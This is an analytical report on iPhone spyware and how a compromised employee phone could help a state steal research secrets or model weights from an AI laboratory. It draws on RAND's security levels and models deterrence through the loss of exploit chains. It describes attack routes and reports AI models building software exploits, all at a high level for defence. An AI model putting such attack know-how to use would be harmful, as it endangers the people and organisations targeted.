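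Ad blockers help only against attacks through ads. A blocker that works only in the browser doesn't cover ads inside other apps, which are sold in the same market. Filters that block known advertising servers across the whole phone cover more, but they may miss a server the attacker has just set up.

Lockdown Mode also gives some protection against exploits delivered through ads, because its browsing restrictions apply to web content inside apps. These restrictions disable some of the technology that such exploits often use.

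### Who remains exposed

A common objection to optional protections is that few people switch them on. Users have to know the setting exists, believe they may be a target and accept that some websites won't work properly. Stelios Kouloglou, the European Parliament member infected with Pegasus in 2022 and 2023, couldn't have used Lockdown Mode without updating his phone, which ran iOS 15.5 during both attacks. The mode arrived with iOS 16.

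The small number of people who use Lockdown Mode matters less for an organization, which can tell the staff most at risk to turn it on. They should enroll their phones in the company's phone management software first, because a phone already in Lockdown Mode can't be enrolled. For everyone else, the best answer to low use is MIE, which works even if the owner doesn't know it exists.

But MIE needs a new phone. Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now told CyberScoop that the people her organization helps often have devices several generations old and can't easily afford new ones. Shelton notes in *Memory Integrity Enforcement = Safer iPhones* that the iPhone 17 started at $799, and recommends Lockdown Mode for people who keep an older phone. Lockdown Mode is free, and Apple's software allocators also protect older phones. But these phones lack the hardware that checks memory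 tags, so an attacker who gets past Lockdown Mode can exploit them more easily than a phone with MIE.

Some older iPhones also have a flaw that Apple can't fix with an update, because it is in startup code built into the chip. Mendes (2026), in *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips*, describes usbliter8, an exploit that attacks this code. Cyber Security News' *Researchers Successfully Booted Jailbroken Version of iOS 27* reports that researchers used the flaw to run a modified test version of iOS 27 on an iPhone 11 Pro. They needed physical access to the phone in a special recovery state, so a remote attacker can't use this method. It is a more serious problem for someone whose phone may be taken at a border or by the police.

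Hardening may also push attackers toward other routes. If iMessage becomes too difficult to attack, they can try ads, other messaging apps or brief physical access to the phone. Calif's list of research includes WeWorm, a zero-click worm that spread through WeChat calls on both iPhones and Android phones. Apple has made MIE available to other app developers, but each has to adopt it, and apps without it may be easier to attack than Apple's own.

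These other routes often have drawbacks for the attacker. Physical access requires someone to get near the phone, which is difficult if the owner lives in another country and keeps it close. Attacks through ads require the attacker to identify the right device in auction data. Attacks on a single app may yield only that app's data. Someone who uses a new iPhone in Lockdown Mode, installs updates promptly and removes unneeded apps leaves a remote attacker with fewer and more expensive options, though a top-tier agency may well be able to pay for them.

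## What an employee's phone would give someone attacking an AI laboratory

Since a top-tier agency may be able to take over even a hardened phone, an AI laboratory has to plan for an employee's phone being infected. In June 2025, iVerify reported possible signs of attacks: very rare iMessage crashes on iPhones belonging to people in politics, media, government and AI companies in the United States and the European Union. iVerify believed that someone had targeted six phones and that two showed "clear signs of successful exploitation". Apple fixed the underlying flaw, which iVerify calls NICKNAME, but denies that anyone used it in an attack.

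### The NICKNAME crashes

iPhone owners can share a name, photo and wallpaper with the people they message. When they change these, the other person's phone processes an update automatically. iVerify's *What’s in a (Nick)name*, the company's technical report, explains that one part of the messaging program could be reading the list of updates while another part was changing it. The program could then use memory it had already given up, and crash. iVerify thinks an attacker could cause this on purpose by sending many updates in quick succession. The attacker might need only a phone number or Apple ID, although in iVerify's tests an update got through only when the two people had already been in contact.

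iVerify looked at crash records from nearly 50,000 phones, collected between April 2024 and January 2025. Its main argument is that the crashes were extremely rare and happened only to people whom a state might want to spy on. How rare they were is unclear. A table in the technical report puts them at 0.0016 percent of all crash files, the text says less than 0.001 percent, and iVerify's blog post at one point says 0.0001 percent.

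The second half of the argument depends on how many of iVerify's users count as likely targets. iVerify found the crash on four phones. If an ordinary bug had struck four phones at random, the chance that all four belonged to likely targets would be 1 in 160,000 if such people made up 5 percent of the sample, and 1 in 16 if they made up half. iVerify says most of its users are ordinary people, but these include employees of technology companies and government agencies, and it also found the crashes on phones from such organizations. It doesn't say whether it decided who was a likely target before it knew whose phones had crashed.

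Two phones provide more specific evidence. One belonged to a senior EU official, who received a threat notification from Apple about 30 days after the crash. Apple therefore believed someone had targeted the official, but the attack could have used a different flaw. On the other phone, several iMessage attachment folders were changed about 20 seconds after the crash, and iVerify later found them empty. Spyware has erased its traces this way before. iVerify acknowledges that the owner might have deleted many messages at once, but says the timing makes it hard to rule out spyware.

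Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, called the flaw a "conventional software bug" and said iVerify had offered no "meaningful technical evidence" of an attack, according to Axios' *Researchers uncover possible iPhone spyware campaign inside U.S* (2025). Krstić cited Apple's own data from iPhones but gave no figures. Apple can see crashes on far more phones than iVerify can, but it could miss some if the attackers stopped infected phones from sending crash reports, as Pegasus appears to have done.

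Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome. Apple markets iPhones partly on their security, and iVerify uses its technical report to promote the monitoring product that found the crashes. NowSecure (2025), which also sells phone security, called iVerify's analysis credible and saw similarities to earlier zero-click attacks.

iVerify is more cautious in its technical report than in its blog post. The report expresses only "moderate confidence" that someone attacked these phones and that at least one attack succeeded. It also says that iVerify could not establish whether Lockdown Mode affects NICKNAME, whereas the company's chief operating officer, Rocky Cole, told Axios that the mode could probably have prevented the infections.

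The flaw was real and an attack is possible, but iVerify did not recover an implant or demonstrate a working exploit. The evidence is therefore much weaker than in the confirmed Pegasus and Graphite cases.

The link to AI is even weaker. iVerify's blog post mentions "A.I. companies", Axios mentions one AI company, and the technical report refers only to technology companies. Neither iVerify nor Axios says what job the person at the AI company had, or whether their phone was one of the two with signs of a successful attack. The case is a reason for laboratories to check their employees' phones, but it doesn't show that anyone has stolen AI secrets this way.

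### What an attacker could learn from the phone

An implant on a researcher's phone would collect the same kinds of data as one on a minister's phone. Conversations are the most obviously useful, including those in a meeting or at dinner. A researcher who would never email a secret might still explain it aloud to a colleague while the phone is on the table.

Contacts, calendars and location data reveal how the laboratory is organized. If six people from different teams start meeting every morning, an attacker can guess that a new project exists and decide whose phones to attack next. Regular trips to a data center may identify someone who works directly with the machines there.

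The phone may also give access to the laboratory's systems. Many people read work email and chat messages on their phones, and some use their phones to approve logins on other computers. If a phone stores an employee's password and receives the code that confirms a login, an attacker who infects the phone can get both.

A phone can help an attacker get into a laptop it isn't connected to. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND, cites research showing that a phone's microphone can pick up the sound of typing well enough, in some circumstances, to identify passwords. The report concludes that malware on an employee's personal phone could steal company passwords.

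Private messages can also help an attacker recruit or blackmail the phone's owner, since they may reveal debts, an affair or anger at a manager. RAND points out that spies don't have to say whom they work for and can choose a story that suits the employee. An employee who thinks AI progress is too fast might help someone who claims to be trying to slow it down, and one who wants the company to be more open might respond to someone posing as a transparency campaigner. Months of messages would help the attacker choose the right story.

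### Secrets, footholds and weights

How useful all this is depends on what the attacker wants. They may want to learn research secrets, such as a better way to train a model, or to gain a *foothold*, meaning access to part of the laboratory's network from which to try to go further. The most ambitious goal is to copy the model weights.

Research secrets are the easiest to get through a phone. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains that weights can stay on a few protected servers, while research ideas are spread across code, documents, chats and people's heads. Some ideas are compact enough to be passed on in a short conversation or a glance at a screen.

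Such ideas can be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. One example they give is training on human feedback, which made language models much more useful. A rival that had learned of this technique before publication could have improved every model it trained from then on, even without obtaining a finished one.

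A stolen method is of little direct use to an attacker without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, although they could sell it to someone who has them. An overheard conversation may also leave out details that took the laboratory months to get right. A major power with its own AI companies would be best able to fill in those details.

To break into a company's systems, attackers usually have to do more than eavesdrop. RAND's 2024 study describes how attackers broke into the password manager LastPass through an employee's home computer. They exploited a flaw in a media program, for which a fix had been available for more than two years, recorded the employee's password as the employee typed it, and used it to reach sensitive company material. China's account of the attack on its time center, which no independent investigator has confirmed, describes a similar route through a network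 administrator's phone. In both accounts, the attackers needed the device of someone with unusually broad access.

Copying the weights is much harder, mainly because of their size. In 2024 RAND wrote that some leading models already took up a terabyte or more. The largest theft reported from a single phone in the Spanish cabinet case, at least 6.3 gigabytes, is less than 1 percent of that. Nobody would keep the weights on a phone, so the phone could only help an attacker reach the servers that hold them. The attacker would still need permission to read the weights and a way to get them out unnoticed.

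### What stands between a phone and the weights

RAND's 2024 study describes five levels of security, from SL1, meant to stop amateurs, to SL5, meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Several of these measures limit what an attacker could do with an employee's phone.

**Hardware security keys.** At RAND's security level SL1, employees confirm logins with a text message or an app, usually on their phone. At SL2, anyone who works with the weights or with code that can access them must use a hardware key, a small separate device that proves who they are. An attacker who controls only the phone then can't approve a new login. But if the employee has already used the key to log in on the phone, the spyware may be able to use the open session. RAND therefore wants employees to use the key again for every sensitive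 action, or after a short interval such as 60 seconds.

A company that manages employees' devices can refuse access to phones that lack updates or required security software. RAND suggests installing security updates on personal devices within seven days at SL2, and critical updates within two days at SL3. At SL3, personal phones must also meet the company's security rules or stay off its network. These measures help against second-hand kits such as Coruna, but a zero-day works even on a fully updated phone. An implant that controls the operating system may also be able to hide from the company's security software.

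**Approval by several people.** At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve any new full copy of the weights. Infecting one phone is then not enough, so the attacker could try to infect a second or use the first employee's chat account to ask a colleague for approval. The colleague is much harder to fool if they check with the employee in person instead of approving because they recognize the name.

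A server that holds the weights can restrict how much data leaves it. At 400 kilobytes an hour, one of RAND's example limits, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. RAND warns that a thief could accept a smaller, less precise copy, but even one a quarter of the size would take about 71 years. But the same limit would let out a 10-kilobyte note explaining a new training method, about 1,700 words, in 90 seconds.

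The limit has to apply to everyone combined. In another RAND example, each approved researcher may take out one gigabyte a month. A single account would need almost 21 years to copy 250 gigabytes, but 50 accounts would need only five months, so RAND also recommends a strict cap on the number of accounts. At SL4, the limit applies to all the protected system's connections combined, and hardware enforces it, for example through cables that can carry only a little data.

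Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

For researchers who need to work directly with the weights, one of RAND's options at SL3 is a room with no outside connections, where guards or other controls keep electronic devices from entering or leaving. At SL4, the company also bans devices near the equipment that stores the weights. An infected phone left outside can't record what people say in the room, though it could still record them if they discuss it on the way home.

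The measures protect the three targets very unevenly:

| Measure | Research secrets | Foothold | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware security keys | Protect documents behind a new login, but not conversations | Block new logins, but not the use of open accounts | Make the first steps harder |
| Company-managed devices | Help mainly against known flaws | Help mainly against known flaws | Help indirectly |
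| Approval by several people | Almost no protection | Stops one account from making sensitive changes alone | Forces the attacker to fool or hack a second person |
| Limits on outgoing data | Almost no protection | Almost no protection | Strong protection if they cover every connection |
| Phone-free rooms | Protect what people say inside | Little protection | Keep infected phones away from the equipment |

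### Plans for top-tier attackers

RAND's 2024 study cites Operation Triangulation, the attack on Kaspersky's iPhones, as evidence that employees' devices can be infected even where security is a high priority. From security level 3 (SL3) upward, it recommends that companies assume attackers have access or abilities nobody expected.

The study also roughly estimates what a state could spend. A standard operation by a leading state might involve 100 specialists for a year and a budget of up to $10 million, and the most capable states could run more than 100 of these a year. A top-priority operation might involve 1,000 people over several years and cost up to $1 billion. The highest advertised price for a phone exploit chain, $20 million, would be a small part of such a budget. RAND adds that an agency can reuse exploits across operations, so the cost per target may be far lower than the advertised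 price.

RAND recommends independent layers of defense against such attackers, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. But if an employee uses the same phone to receive login codes, approve code changes and get security alerts, three layers that seem independent may fail together.

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5, its highest security level, was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from 2026, is the first version of a standard for AI data centers based on that level. It aims for security that would plausibly stop top-priority state operations without making researchers needlessly unproductive.

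Brass-Gershovich and colleagues focused on the people who work with data centers rather than on the data centers themselves. They consulted 20 experts at a workshop in May 2025, and later sought comments from people attending the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI developers. The experts considered recruitment, careless talk and other ways of getting information through people the most serious threat to research secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also found that hacked devices and audio surveillance are often only one step in a plan to steal model weights, but become primary threats when the target is an idea.

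The study's main remedy is *compartmentalization*, which limits each person to the information their own work requires. At the highest levels of protection, it describes isolated and shielded workplaces, background checks to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communications. The study predicts that protecting secrets this way would disrupt daily work more than protecting weights does, because the secrets are part of ordinary conversations. It describes what each level of protection would require, not what any laboratory has adopted.

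AI tools can weaken these compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to much of a company's code could reveal information to employees who aren't supposed to see it. If an employee can use such an assistant from a phone, someone who controls the phone may be able to use it too, and get access to far more than the employee has ever read.

### How far internal design can make up for an infected phone

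People who favor focusing on a laboratory's internal systems argue that what a phone can reach matters more than how hard it is to hack, and for model weights they are largely right. A laboratory can make one infected phone almost useless for copying the weights by keeping them off ordinary employees' computers, limiting outgoing data and requiring several approvals for access. Even the best phone security would not help much if the laboratory left an unprotected copy on a forgotten server.

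The argument also mostly holds for footholds. Most employees don't need to control important systems from a phone. But some have to respond when a system fails at night, and companies often give them emergency access that bypasses normal checks. RAND's 2024 study singles out this kind of access as a particular concern. A laboratory could require these employees to use a separate computer and a hardware key, but that would slow their response to emergencies.

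Internal design does less to protect research secrets. Suppose a laboratory has 20 important secrets. If every researcher knows all of them, one infected phone could reveal them all. If each researcher knows only two, an attacker who wants all 20 has to infect at least ten phones, and each new target adds to the risk of discovery. But an attacker who wants only one specific secret may still need just one phone.

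Compartmentalization protects a laboratory least when the infected phone belongs to one of its leaders. A head of research needs to know about all the projects to decide which one gets more computing power. Some executives also need to know about all of them, and perhaps so do the assistants who arrange their meetings. These people also tend to travel, talk to outsiders and rely heavily on their phones.

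A laboratory could copy the Finnish foreign ministry's rule of keeping the more secret documents off phones, and require employees to leave their phones outside sensitive meetings. It would still have to rely on employees not to discuss the same subjects at home, in a taxi or at a conference.

A laboratory can also protect its weights and its research secrets to different degrees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that applies the fourth level of security to its weights but only the second to its research ideas, because it considers the weights a more likely target. Even if this stopped a state from copying the company's current model, the state might still learn how to build the next one through employees' phones.

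Phone security therefore matters a great deal for the few people who know several major secrets or have emergency access. A new iPhone in Lockdown Mode and regular forensic checks cost little compared with training a leading model. For most other employees, a laboratory probably gains more by removing access from their phones than by trying to secure every phone against a top-tier agency.

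## Whether the risk of exposure would slow a state attacking an AI laboratory

A state that hacks a researcher's phone risks losing the exploit chain it used. If that risk were high enough, the state might attack later or less often, even if no defense could reliably keep it out. This argument has five premises:

1. The state needs a scarce exploit chain to get what it wants from the laboratory.
2. The laboratory monitors its employees' phones well enough that someone will probably notice the attack.
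3. Once someone notices, the chain stops working.
4. The state needs months to replace it.
5. A delay of some months makes a real difference.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent.

### Whether the state needs a scarce chain

Apple's engineers write that spyware chains "cost millions of dollars" and target very few people (quoted in Willison, 2025). That is true of attacks on fully updated phones, but a state may have cheaper options.

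One way for a state to lose less from exposure is to use flaws that already have a fix. *Russia-Linked Hackers Hit iOS, Android Devices With Exploit Chains via Watering Holes* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign in which a Russian state group planted exploits for such flaws on websites. According to *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android*, Apple had fixed the iPhone flaws between May 2024 and February 2026, so the group did not risk losing anything scarce. A laboratory can close off this option by making employees install updates within days.

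The routes that don't involve phones are harder to close off. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI in 2026. Breaking into a company falls far short of copying its model weights, but Hacktron had far fewer resources than an intelligence agency. A state can also recruit an employee or hack the equipment that connects the laboratory to the internet.

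So the first premise is false for attacks on laboratories in general, but it holds when the state wants to hear what a particular researcher says in private, the researcher keeps their phone updated, and nobody close to them will inform on them. The argument for delay therefore applies more to research secrets than to model weights.

### Whether anyone would notice in time

iVerify argues that investigators can detect advanced iPhone spyware only through slow forensic work, which is "easily bypassed by cleaner malware". The company sells an alternative, but the record partly supports it. Forensic checks have caught Pegasus many times, while Operation Triangulation went unnoticed for more than three years. Kaspersky found it through unusual traffic on its office Wi-Fi, which a laboratory could also monitor. But that wouldn't cover a phone that sends its data over the mobile network or from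 the owner's home.

Even successful monitoring may find an implant too late. Suppose a laboratory checks every phone once a month, and each check has a 50 percent chance of detecting an implant if there is one. An implant will go undetected for about six weeks on average, long enough to record many meetings. If each check has only a 10 percent chance, the average is nine and a half months. Both figures assume that the checks are independent, but an implant that evades one check will probably evade the next in the same way.

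The second premise is plausible if the attacker uses a spyware company's product, because investigators know what traces to look for. There is no good evidence that exposure is likely when a top-tier agency uses its own implant, even at a company that checks its phones.

### Whether exposure destroys the chain

An attacker can keep using an exploit chain after someone finds the implant, until someone also recovers the exploit or at least learns enough about the flaw for Apple or Google to fix it. Citizen Lab had the FORCEDENTRY files in a backup for months before anyone recognized them, and NSO could use the exploit all that time.

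The fix may also reach some phones late. Apple fixed a flaw in CoreGraphics, its drawing software, in late September 2026, after reports that attackers might have used it against selected people. *Apple Backports Fix for Exploited CoreGraphics Flaw to Older iPhones and iPads* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that older devices got the fix in October. An attacker can also sometimes replace a fixed flaw with another and keep the rest of the chain, as DarkSword's developers showed.

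Still, the third premise mostly holds. If the laboratory captures the exploit and sends it to the phone's maker, the state can no longer use that version of the chain on updated phones, which the laboratory's employees should be carrying.

### How AI changes the time to replace a chain

Past cases suggest that replacing one part of an exploit chain takes weeks or months. NSO needed about two months to find a new way into WhatsApp in 2019. AI could make replacing a part much faster, but it could also help defenders find the flaws that a state is saving for later.

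In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided not to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks" and announces Project Glasswing, which uses it to secure important software. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine these into a complete attack.

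Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that 1,000 of the model's bug-hunting runs cost $20,000 in computing power. It also quotes Anthropic's researchers saying they have nearly a dozen cases in which the model combined two to four flaws into a working attack on the Linux kernel. In another test, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*, the model started with 100 known Linux flaws, picked 40 that looked exploitable, and built working exploits for more than half of those.

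The ability to exploit flaws would help a state rebuild an exploit chain, but AI has also become very useful for finding flaws, which defenders need to do to get them fixed. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026), Anthropic reported 62 serious flaws in Chrome to Google, which had fixed them all by October. Thirteen allowed an escape from a sandbox. Apple's notes for iOS 26.6, from July, credit two Anthropic researchers "with Claude" for a flaw in the iPhone's browser engine, and someone who used GLM, a Chinese model, for another.

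The same notes credit a single kernel flaw to about 20 people, some of whom seem to have worked in teams. A state saving that flaw would have had little chance of keeping it. The flaw may have been easy to find, since Apple says only that it could let an app crash the phone, and the credits don't show how many of the finders used AI. By contrast, a 2017 RAND study of one group's exploits found that outsiders discovered only about 6 percent of the group's flaws in a typical year. At that rate, a chain of four flaws has a 78 percent chance of lasting a year. If AI raised the rate to 30 percent, the chance would fall to 24 percent.

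### What AI has done to phones so far

Nobody has publicly shown an AI model independently building a complete zero-click chain against an updated iPhone. The Hacker News describes five exploit chains that an unreleased Anthropic model built with little human help. One used four flaws to take over a computer running Chrome after a single visit to a web page. Of the two that affect phones, the Safari chain only let a malicious website read data from other sites where the user was logged in, and the Android chain required someone to connect to the phone by USB.

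People working with AI have got further. Calif, the security company that demonstrated a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro in October 2026, used AI models to analyze Apple's software and look for flaws, according to WinFuture. Its earlier attack on a Mac with Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) took about a week to develop. Calif writes that the AI found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known types, but that getting past a protection as new as MIE took human expertise.

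*Calif MIE, Part I* reports that a researcher gave much the same task to Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and left the technical choices to it. The model reportedly completed every intermediate step set for it but did not get full control of the system. This near-success suggests that keeping one company's model private won't hold back other countries for long.

Leaked exploits may help AI with the parts that are difficult for it. iVerify writes that the techniques for attacking iPhones used to be secrets held by a few companies and government contractors. But Calif's *Learning to Jailbreak an iPhone with Claude (Part 1)* describes how a researcher used Claude to take apart the leaked Coruna kit and adapt its Safari exploit to a Mac. Claude also wrote a variant of its own.

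Parker, iVerify's chief product officer, argues in *AI-Accelerated Exploit Development Is Collapsing the iOS Security Model* for a conclusion that the public evidence doesn't yet support for updated phones. In March 2026, Charrier and colleagues at Google expected AI to speed up both attackers and defenders. They also wrote that Chinese espionage groups may already need less time to develop exploits and pass them to one another.

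Which side gains from AI depends on whether it speeds up the loss of exploit chains more than their replacement. Suppose a state's chain lasts 24 months on average and takes six months to replace, and the state starts on a new one only after losing the old one. The state then has a working chain 80 percent of the time. If defenders' use of AI cuts the life of a chain to six months and nothing else changes, that share falls to 50 percent. If the state's own use of AI also cuts the replacement time to one month, the share rises to 86 percent, slightly above the original 80 percent.

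The fourth premise is therefore still reasonable for a complete zero-click chain against the newest phones, but it is getting weaker. It will probably hold longest for states whose AI is well behind what Apple and Google can use. A state that stole the weights of a model like Mythos Preview could use the model to help build its next chain.

### What a few months are worth

The pace of AI research gives a rough idea of how much a delay would set a state back. Better methods halved the computing power a model needs about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to a figure cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. If that rate continues and a state makes no progress of its own, a six-month delay in stealing the latest methods would leave it needing about 68 percent more computing power to keep up, and a three-month delay about 30 percent more. These are serious handicaps in a close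 race, though a state with good researchers would make up part of the gap by itself.

A delay matters less if the state wants model weights. If it has to wait six months, it can steal a newer model, and loses only the use of the old one in the meantime. If the laboratory discovers the attack after the secret has been stolen, exposing the exploit chain delays only the next theft. The fifth premise holds best when the laboratory uses the delay well, for example by moving its secrets off phones before the state can try again.

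### Weighing the chain against the prize

A state deciding whether to attack would compare what it might gain with what it might lose. Here is an example with these assumptions, which are mostly invented:

- A new chain costs $20 million, the highest price a broker has advertised.
- The attack has a 25 percent chance of exposing the chain.
- The laboratory's model is worth $1 billion to the state. (RAND thought a top-priority operation might cost up to that much.)
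- The attack raises the state's chance of getting the model by ten percentage points, which is worth $100 million.
- The state uses the same chain in other operations, and would lose intelligence worth $300 million before it could replace it.
- If the laboratory discovers the attack, it improves its security and lowers the state's chance of getting the model by other routes by 20 percentage points, which costs the state $200 million.

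The average loss from the chain itself is 25 percent of $20 million, or $5 million. This is almost no deterrent when the gain is $100 million. The chain would have to cost $400 million for its loss alone to cancel out the gain.

The other losses are much larger:

| Average cost to the state | Chain shared with other operations | Separate chain for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| The chain | $5 million | $20 million |
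| Other operations | $75 million | Nothing |
| Loss of surprise | $50 million | $50 million |
| Total | $130 million | $70 million |

If the state uses the same exploit chain on the laboratory and on its other targets, the attack costs more than it is worth, and the state should hold back. But it can avoid most of the loss from exposure by buying a second chain and using it only on the laboratory. Even if the state counts the second chain's full $20 million price as lost from the start, the attack costs less than the $100 million it is worth.

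The result also depends heavily on the value of the model. If the model is worth $10 billion, the attack is worth $1 billion. The cost of losing surprise rises to $500 million, but the other costs stay the same, so the state should attack even with the shared chain.

The risk of diplomatic trouble would also help deter a state, but perhaps only slightly, since exposure so often fails to identify the attacker. Spain's courts never found out who had hacked the prime minister's phone.

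Exposure seems to deter a state mainly when the exploit chain is also valuable for other operations. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw several groups using DarkSword in separate campaigns, so one discovery could disrupt all of them. But an agency with its own chains can reserve one for its most important target.

### How a short target list and a spare chain cut the delay

A state that needs to hack only a few people is less likely to lose its chain, and a state with a spare can continue after losing one. The table assumes that a replacement takes 180 days and counts only the first time the state has no working chain left. The risk per person is the chance that attacking one person exposes the chain.

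| People attacked | Risk per person | Average delay with one chain | Average delay with one spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 117 days | 48 days |
| 10 | 1% | 17 days | Less than 1 day |
| 3 | 10% | 49 days | 5 days |
| 3 | 1% | 5 days | Less than 1 day |

These averages combine many attacks that are not delayed with a few that are delayed by six months. They are also slightly too high, because a chain exposed by the last person on the list causes no delay.

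A spare exploit chain helps this much only if it shares no flaws with the first. Coruna's five kernel exploits were all developed from the same code, so a thorough investigation of one might have led Apple to the others. The laboratory will also be more alert after the first discovery, which raises the risk of exposure with each remaining target.

### What a laboratory would have to do

A laboratory can raise the risk of exposure that a state takes with each person it targets, though it can't control how many exploit chains the state has. In the table, raising the risk per person from 1 percent to 10 percent increases the delay from 17 days to 117 for an attacker with one chain and ten targets.

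The laboratory would need regular forensic checks of the phones that matter most, including personal ones. It should keep old backups and records of network traffic, because investigators may not know what to look for until months later. Employees may not want their employer to go through their private phones, so an outside specialist could do the checks and report only signs of an attack. Calif found a monitoring system in a test version of iOS 27.2, and if Apple opens it to security companies, they could watch for attacks continuously.

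Employees also have to report threat notifications immediately. Stelios Kouloglou, the member of the European Parliament, doesn't recall seeing any of the three that Apple sent him. A laboratory could keep replacement phones ready, so that someone who gets a warning can hand over their phone, without restarting it, and keep working. It should also make clear that nobody will get into trouble for being hacked.

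The laboratory has to send anything it finds to Apple or Google quickly, including the exploit files if it has them. When Citizen Lab sent Apple the FORCEDENTRY files, Apple released a fix within six days. A company might prefer to keep an embarrassing break-in to itself, but it can share the evidence privately. If it tells no one, the state can keep using the same exploit chain.

Laboratories would gain a lot from sharing what they find with each other. Suppose a state uses one exploit chain on three people at each of five laboratories, and each person targeted brings an independent 10 percent risk of exposing it. Any one laboratory has only a 27 percent chance of exposing the chain, but the chance that at least one does is 79 percent. With a prompt warning, the others could then protect themselves, or at least learn which traces to look for.

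Deterrence also requires the state to believe that it will probably lose the exploit chain. Checking phones in complete secrecy may catch an attack but won't discourage one, so a laboratory could announce that it examines employees' phones and sends what it finds to the phone makers, while keeping its methods and schedule secret.
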